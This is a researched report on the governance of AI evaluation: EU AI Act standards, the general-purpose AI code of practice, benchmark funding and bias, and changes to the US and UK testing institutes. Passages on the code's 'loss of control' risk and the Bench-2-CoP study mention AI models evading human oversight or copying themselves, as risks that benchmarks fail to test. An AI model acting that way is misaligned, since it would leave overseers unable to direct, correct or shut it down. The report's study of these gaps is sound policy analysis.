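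Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial control over what it publishes, prefers projects with public results, and discloses industry sponsorship and access to data. It does not lobby or recommend policies. These commitments directly address the secrecy over FrontierMath. They do less to address financial dependence, because Epoch publishes the size of its large donations but not of its contracts with developers. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. Financial auditors usually may not own shares in the companies they audit, and an evaluator of AI models could reasonably adopt the same rule.

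Access can be as important as money. Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but before release the developer decides what an outside evaluator can see and for how long. An evaluator who publishes harsh results may worry about not being invited back, whether or not the developer would exclude them. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, at least for the evaluators who had it, but disclosing funding doesn't.

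### Why rankings attract money

Companies and governments were paying for rankings long before chatbots existed. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to the early 1960s, when several laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting and each tested its method on its own data. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got 19.6% on the new data. Highleyman then offered the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He warned that they were an incomplete and temporary standard, but other researchers used them because they were available.

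Governments, by contrast, became interested because shared tests let officials see who was making progress without having to trust the researchers' own accounts, which fits Porter's history of quantification. The US defence research agency DARPA spent millions of dollars on AI in the 1960s with few conditions, and the disappointing results contributed to a collapse in funding in the 1970s. In 1986 a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, revived the funding by giving every laboratory the same task, data and measure of success, with a separate government agency running the tests. One complaint was that it felt like being in first grade again, but some laboratories that received no DARPA money joined the tests anyway.

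In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. About 40,000 teams entered. Netflix paid only the winner, so the prize came to about $25 per team. The teams got a chance at the money, a public ranking and 100 million film ratings, which few people outside large companies could have found elsewhere. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the result, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It had also begun streaming films, so it could now see what people watched.

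Orr and Kang see this history as a warning that competitors may chase a number after it has stopped being useful. The history also explains why sponsors like rankings, which are easy for outsiders to understand and let a sponsor draw on the work of many people while paying few of them. A shared test can also make an unknown research group's result credible. The history does not show how much of the money would have come without rankings, but DARPA's experience suggests that government funding, at least, would have been harder to get.

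### Can ordinary benchmarking be unjust?

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking can do harm even when nobody cheats. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term *structural injustice* for the harm that arises when many people pursue their own reasonable aims within accepted rules, and the combined result holds some groups back and benefits others. They find four of Young's five forms of oppression in AI benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism.

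Young used "exploitation" to mean a regular transfer of the benefits of one group's work to another. Researchers in small laboratories spend their time improving scores on a few popular tests, and rich companies can and do turn the improvements into products, but the researchers also gain citations, jobs and access to one another's methods. Calling this exchange exploitative requires showing that it is unequal and hard to refuse. Branford and Kraft give plausible reasons to think it is, but do not measure how much each side gains. The FrontierMath mathematicians more clearly lost control over their work, but this happened because of identifiable decisions by Epoch and OpenAI, not the structure of the field.

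The cost of computing power can marginalise university groups by shutting them out. Most popular language benchmarks also test only English, which can marginalise speakers of other languages. Branford and Kraft argue that developers have little reason to pay for training data in other languages if it will not raise their scores. Serving customers who speak those languages is another reason to pay for it, though a weaker one where people have less money to spend. MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU questions, was among the ten benchmarks most popular with Western developers in 2025. This suggests that tests in other languages can get attention, but MMMLU also fits the complaint that such tests usually begin as English ones.

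The argument about powerlessness is that skilled researchers can take part in benchmarking without being able to change its terms, while the public has to trust scores it cannot check. Baack and colleagues' results complicate this argument, because most of the benchmarks they found appeared in only one developer's announcements. If a few tests dominated the field, developers would have to report them. Instead, developers seem to have wide freedom to choose the tests that suit them. The companies that decide which benchmarks to publicise may therefore have more power than the people who write them.

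Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's outlook is treated as universal. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A model could score well on such a test and still do poorly on questions about most of the world. Broad labels make this harm worse, as when a test is presented as a measure of general knowledge.

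They call the resulting injustice *avoidable*, the political theorist Maeve McKeown's term for cases where powerful people or organisations could change an unjust structure but do not. There is some evidence that large developers have this power. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and published its reasons, including evidence that leading models had already seen some of the problems. But abandoning a flawed test is easier than persuading competitors to adopt a fairer one, particularly if a company expects to do worse on it. Large developers probably have to share responsibility with one another and with the governments and funders that reward high scores.

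Whether benchmarks hurt small laboratories also depends on the alternative. Without public tests, buyers and funders would have to rely more on reputation, which would favour famous companies even more. A university group that cannot afford to train the best model can still run a cheap public benchmark on someone else's. Ren and colleagues needed public benchmarks to show that many safety scores mostly tracked capability, and Highleyman's punch cards exposed an inflated claim for little more than the cost of postage. These benefits shrink when a test is secret, when one company has privileged access to it, or when running it takes a lot of computing power.

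Branford and Kraft recommend repeated local evaluations in which the people affected help decide what counts as a good result. These could catch failures that a general benchmark misses, such as a chatbot misunderstanding how people in one region describe their symptoms. They would also cost more. OpenAI could afford to pass 50 different local evaluations, but a start-up with ten employees might not, unless a government paid for the tests or different regions agreed to share part of them.

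## How did European law come to depend on technical standards and codes?

In the European Union, private organisations write many of the technical standards that companies use to show that they have obeyed the law. Before 1985, European governments often tried to agree on a product's technical details in the legislation itself, which could take years. Under the New Approach, introduced that year, lawmakers set only the essential requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a small child. Standards bodies then work out how large the parts must be and how a laboratory should test them.

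The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends this system to AI. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. The companies that develop these systems, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act does not define this level, and lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply most of the missing detail. The European Commission, the Union's executive, requests these standards but does not write them.

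### One requirement from start to finish

Quality management was the first of the Act's requirements to pass through every stage. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write down how it designs, tests and monitors the system, how it handles data and reports serious incidents, and who in the company is responsible for what.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. It revised the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its working groups draft the texts, and delegations from the national organisations vote and make the strategic decisions.

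An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large American companies pressed JTC 21 to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing JTC 21's work on quality management. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the group that 42001 was a poor fit because it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

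The experts also disagreed about the meaning of risk. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO 42001 is about risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's software wrongly rejected 500 loan applicants, for example, the bank could call this an acceptable risk under the ISO definition because it could offset the lost interest against its savings on staff, even though the applicants would get none of those savings. The experts eventually agreed to go through ISO 42001 line by line and depart from it where the Act required. By then, Corporate Europe Observatory reports, the dispute had held up the work for more than a year.

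A finished draft normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national member, and then to a formal vote of the members. The European Commission then decides whether the standard does what the law requires. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its own officials would assess the AI standards, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. In a trial run in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

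On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited the finished text, EN 18286, in the Official Journal, where the Union publishes its laws (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Providers that implement it are now presumed to conform with Article 17.

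The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If a provider follows the standard, an authority that suspects a breach of Article 17 must show why the standard was not enough. If the provider uses its own method, it must show that the method meets the legal requirement. Providers are free to do that, but most will probably follow the standard because it is cheaper and safer.

The presumption covers only the requirement that the standard addresses. A company could keep exemplary records of how it tested its exam-marking software and still sell software that marks badly. For the presumption to cover accuracy, the company would need to follow another standard, under Article 15, which is harder to write. An error rate of 10% might be tolerable in software that suggests practice questions but not in software that decides who fails. A standard for many kinds of system can specify how to measure and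 report accuracy much more easily than how much accuracy is enough.

Standards can also determine whether anyone outside the company checks a system. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must pay an independent organisation, known as a notified body, to assess the system.

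### Product safety and fundamental rights

A laboratory can test whether a toy is a choking hazard by dropping its parts into a cylinder about the size of a small child's throat. People may argue about the size of the cylinder, but they agree on what choking is. They may disagree, however, about what a test for discrimination should detect.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. Software that selects 90% of the qualified applicants and nobody else will pick 54 people from A and 27 from B. Qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups, but applicants from A are twice as likely to be selected overall. If the software had to pick 40 from each group instead, it would reject at least 20 qualified people from A and accept at least 10 unqualified people from B. A standard that requires a test for bias must specify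 whether to compare selection rates among qualified applicants or among all applicants, or leave that choice to the provider.

When an employer's practice puts one group at a disadvantage, European courts ask whether the employer has a good reason for it and whether a less harmful practice would work. The answers depend on the job and the evidence, but a standards committee has to choose its method before it knows about any particular case.

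Article 9 of the Act raises a similar difficulty because it requires the risks that remain after a provider's precautions to be "acceptable". Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step against bias and the harm might remain. The European Commission conceded that including fundamental rights in product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It responded by requiring CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on rights and include a wider range of participants.

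A presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not protect an employer from a claim under discrimination law. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated other people, so she may lack evidence. A standard that required providers to record error rates for each group could help her get it. The objection that standards committees lack legitimacy is therefore strongest when they decide how much harm to rights is acceptable, and weaker when they only decide what companies must measure and disclose.

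### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who write the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory used mainly LinkedIn profiles and posts to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21, and published its count in January 2025.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
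| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had a single representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership, but it saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members were more likely to appear than others. That seems optimistic, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from it. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 names were right, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the experts, and civil society from 6.5% to 35%.

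In its reply of January 2025, the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority. By February 2026 it was citing a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because many consultants could reasonably call themselves independent. If Corporate Europe Observatory's 24 consultants moved to that category, companies would make up only 38% of its sample. But consultants may also work for companies, and they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so neither count can establish whether industry has a majority. Outsiders also cannot check the survey results or see how many people responded, because the results are on an internal platform.

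The number of participants is an imperfect guide to influence. A multinational can join the national standards organisation of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. These accounts come from interviews, several of them anonymous, but the rules plainly allow the advantage they describe.

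National delegations also have votes that civil society lacks. EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a right to take part without voting. The EU pays the four a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not just AI. Civil society is often even scarcer in the national committees that decide how to vote. It had two of the 89 members of the British AI committee.

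Some evidence suggests that large companies' influence has limits. The organisation for small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions' representative leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Large companies also did not get everything they wanted, since ISO/IEC 42001 was rejected as a ready-made answer.

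### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the interests behind the consultants and the minutes of meetings. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025.

European Ombudsman Anjinho's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest exists in making them available. Anjinho found these rulings hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it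 was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

The European Commission replied that this quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it had a duty to monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could advise on the law but not vote or draft. The Commission defended the secrecy of the drafts by arguing that a standard has no legal effect, and so is not part of EU law, until the Official Journal cites it. It added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

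In a statement attached to that reply, CEN and CENELEC cited an internal rule that working documents should not go outside the bodies cooperating in the work. They also mentioned the public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter provides limited information. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards organisation. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents had taken nine months.

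The Commission's legal distinction may be correct, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the committee has made its main choices. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

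The complainant had suggested copying the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. The objection is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but it doesn't apply to a rule that only makes them disclose it. Such a rule could let consultants take part if they name their clients.

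On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to raise the matter with the standards organisations, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman cannot force an institution to act, so the result depends on the Commission, which has always said that CEN and CENELEC's internal rules are for those bodies to decide.

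### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Under Article 41, the Act already lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" instead if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, don't follow the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Meeting these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as meeting the standards. Yeung and Shaw favour specifications written by the Commission, while Mueller and Yoo defend private standards.

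The main argument for the Commission is that it can be held responsible. Parliament can question the commissioners and remove them, courts can review the Commission's decisions, and citizens have a right to request its documents. If a rule on acceptable bias turned out badly, people would know whom to blame. With a harmonised standard, the committee that wrote the text and the Commission that approved it can each point to the other.

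An advantage of private standards is that they draw on people who build and test the systems. The European Commission praises them for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Companies that sell in several countries also benefit when European and international standards are similar. If the Commission wrote the rules, it would still have to consult companies, which could lobby its officials instead of joining a committee.

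Some parts of a standard depend more on expertise and others more on authority. Engineers can specify better than officials how to protect a log file from tampering, but they have no special authority to decide how many qualified applicants an employer may wrongly reject. The Commission could therefore set the limits that affect people's rights and leave the test methods to JTC 21, although the two are sometimes hard to separate, as with the job applicants.

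For now the Commission prefers the existing system. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It has since become slightly more open to alternatives. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), on 6 October 2026 it proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would allow more use of alternative specifications, increase transparency and make some standards free to read. Parliament and the national governments still have to consider the proposal.

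### How late standards moved the deadline

According to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, the Commission hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025. They were still unfinished in October 2025, when *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. This saves time but somewhat limits participation, because a small drafting group has less room for the organisations that already struggle to attend.

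One of the main standards had reached the Official Journal by late October 2026. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.)

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Yes |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | No |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | No |
| Managing bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | No |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | No |
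| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | No |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | No |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | No |

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start once the Commission decided that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for some duties and August 2028 for others. When the law took effect would therefore have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead.

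| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* calls the reason for the delay "operational rather than political". It explains that the full set of standards was not expected until late 2026 and that several countries had been slow to appoint the authorities and notified bodies that would enforce the law. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements whose technical details did not yet exist.

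The delay still gave companies more time, while job applicants and students must wait longer for the Act's protections, which may never arrive for some systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* notes that the high-risk rules cover systems in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. (The position of public authorities is less clear.) A company that starts using a hiring system in mid-2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable.

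Late standards were only one cause of the delay. The Omnibus was a wider attempt to reduce the burden of digital regulation, and some governments and companies wanted a delay regardless of the standards. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at international level. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took up more than a year, but that does not show that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

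The timetable may have been the larger problem. European standards take about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland, and the Commission now wants to reduce this to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the original request to citation. JTC 21 was therefore faster than average, but lawmakers had set deadlines that the normal process could not meet.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

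The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard for them could be ready. The Act therefore provided for an interim code of practice. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

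Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission received 430 submissions and that nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals wanted to take part. The Observatory criticised the process because model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters' list of risks became shorter during the negotiations.

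| Version | Named systemic risks | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Moved to a list of further risks for possible consideration |
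| Final code, July 2025 | The same four risks as in the third draft | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, and assess those they identify as systemic |

Signatories must always assess the four risks in the final list. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. "Harmful manipulation" means influencing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example through deception targeted at particular groups. For everything else, including discrimination and threats to privacy, the provider looks for possible risks and judges whether they are systemic. If it concludes that a risk is not systemic, it has no further duty under the code to test for it.

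Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft. They argued that lawmakers had deliberately included fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk and that the drafters had no authority to make assessing those risks optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Meta and Google, by contrast, complained publicly that the planned requirements were too demanding.

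The companies may have got discrimination removed, but the sequence of drafts does not prove it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate too, so a drafter could have removed discrimination without any pressure from industry. On the other hand, the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias among the risks of general-purpose models, and a widely used model can spread the same bias through thousands of products. The final wording looks like a compromise, since it restored a duty to consider these risks but not to assess them in every case.

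OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order changes and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge them by fines.

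The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines the code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. A provider must assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is effective. It must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power these jobs need. The report interprets the code using lawyers' methods for reading statutes, such as considering the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the rule, and adds a checklist. Signing the code is voluntary, but this advice may soon determine what regulators expect of companies that have signed.

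### Do popular benchmarks test for these risks?

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the code directs providers to consider. The researchers used a language model to classify 194,955 benchmark questions by which of these capabilities and tendencies, if any, each one tested. They then calculated what share of each benchmark's relevant questions fell into each category.

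On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, all of which bear on loss of control.

The percentages depend heavily on how the judge sorts the questions. An earlier version of the paper put made-up answers at 53.7% and discriminatory bias second, at 28.9%. Many questions could fit more than one category, since a wrong answer about a social group may be a sign of bias, unreliability or invention. The finding of no coverage depends less on the sorting, because a question about history or medicine does not test self-replication under any reasonable reading.

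The number of questions in a test is also a poor measure of its quality. Ten long tasks in which an agent tries to copy itself to another computer could reveal more about loss of control than 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Specialist evaluators set such tasks, but the popular benchmarks that the study examined do not include them. The code allows providers to use red teaming, simulations and human trials as well as benchmarks. But a provider that relied only on popular benchmarks would have no evidence about whether its model can copy itself, even though loss of control is one of the four risks it must always assess.

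## How have governments changed what their own evaluators measure?

The European Union leaves most testing under its AI Act to the companies that build AI systems. The United States and the United Kingdom have no comparable law, but in 2023 each announced a government institute to test advanced models. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and neither institute can block a release. But the institutes choose which dangers to examine, and they can tell the public what they find unless someone stops them. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, which does not necessarily mean the work has changed.

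### Names and mandates

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

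| Institute | Risks in its mandate |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| CAISI, June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| CAISSI, autumn 2026 | The same as CAISI |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Dangerous capabilities, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control |
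| UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech |

The American center's mandate changed most in June 2025, when the government removed individual rights from it. The center also gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists. This puts the center in an awkward position, because a harsh public report on an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for regulating it.

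ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The department then made national security the center's main subject. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still wanted models checked for safety. He said in May 2025 that companies needed a place to go for this, but that the government would not regulate them, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

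The institute's tests for weapons and hacking risks continued largely as before under its new name, but its work on rights did not. Some observers nonetheless thought little had changed. A few days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities under a name that kept the word "safety". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of its "core mission under a new name".

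The second American renaming, unlike the first, barely changed the evaluator's stated tasks. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the order did not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* adds that, under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. CAISSI's list of tasks closely follows the June 2025 list that SSTI reproduced, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name may still confuse people, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

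The British government announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's 2023 launch document had included effects on society among the subjects to evaluate. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its researchers have since continued to study how well chatbots persuade people on political questions, so the new limits are less strict than the announcement suggested.

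The two institutes differ more in funding and staff than in name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that the UK institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The funding ratios differ, perhaps because the journalists used different years or exchange rates, but both show a large gap.

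Transformer also points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some and reported them privately. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

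### The instruction to revise NIST's risk framework

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It presented this as a way to protect free speech, and Trump signed his order against "woke AI" the same month.

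Read literally, the instruction would have a limited effect on testing. NIST would have to delete the passage that asks organisations to give priority to diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. But the plan did not name the passage that lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Because the framework is voluntary, a company could go on testing for discrimination or misinformation in any case. The deletion would matter more to an employee who has to justify the cost of a misinformation test and can no longer cite a government document.

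It is unclear whether NIST has carried out the instruction. NIST's list of AI news up to October 2026 includes new guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on managing incidents, but no revised risk framework. This is only weak evidence that NIST hasn't acted, because a revision could be under way. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has acted on another part of the Action Plan, which asked it to include AI in its guidance on incident response. For now, the instruction is good evidence of what the White House wanted, but it does little to show that anyone has changed how they test AI.

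### Secret questions and secret thresholds

The government's tests of hacking ability changed more visibly. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order works. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies then ask its developer for up to 30 days of access before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

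CAISI's mandate was to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The order therefore gave the decisive cyber test to another part of the government, though CAISI's task list stayed the same.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised its framework for testing AI models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the tests cover only a model's offensive cyber capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

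A week earlier, NIST had launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that NIST withholds from developers, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. A division of NIST other than CAISI runs the programme. As with FrontierMath's secret problems, withholding the data makes it harder for developers to train on the test and for outsiders to find its mistakes.

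Outsiders know that the White House's tests cover hacking, but not which skills they test or what score triggers extra scrutiny. Students usually know the syllabus and pass mark for an exam even when the questions are secret. Suppose the threshold is 25 out of 50 hacking tasks and a model solves 28, but faulty scoring software misses five of its solutions. The model would score 23 and avoid the extra scrutiny, and nobody outside the agencies could discover the error.

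The White House has some good arguments for secrecy. Published hacking tasks could give attackers ideas, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the standard could stay secret without the same official writing and applying it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, whose staff can work with classified material, assess the process while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend on government sponsors such as the Defense Department, not on money from AI developers, so they would be a better check on industry than on the government.

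### The halt in published assessments

A few days after Trump signed the June order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

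The same report suggests two motives: Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations, and some officials thought Cairncross and his allies also wanted more control over the evaluations. The companies did not simply welcome the silence; OpenAI, for example, had argued for preserving CAISI's power. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation.

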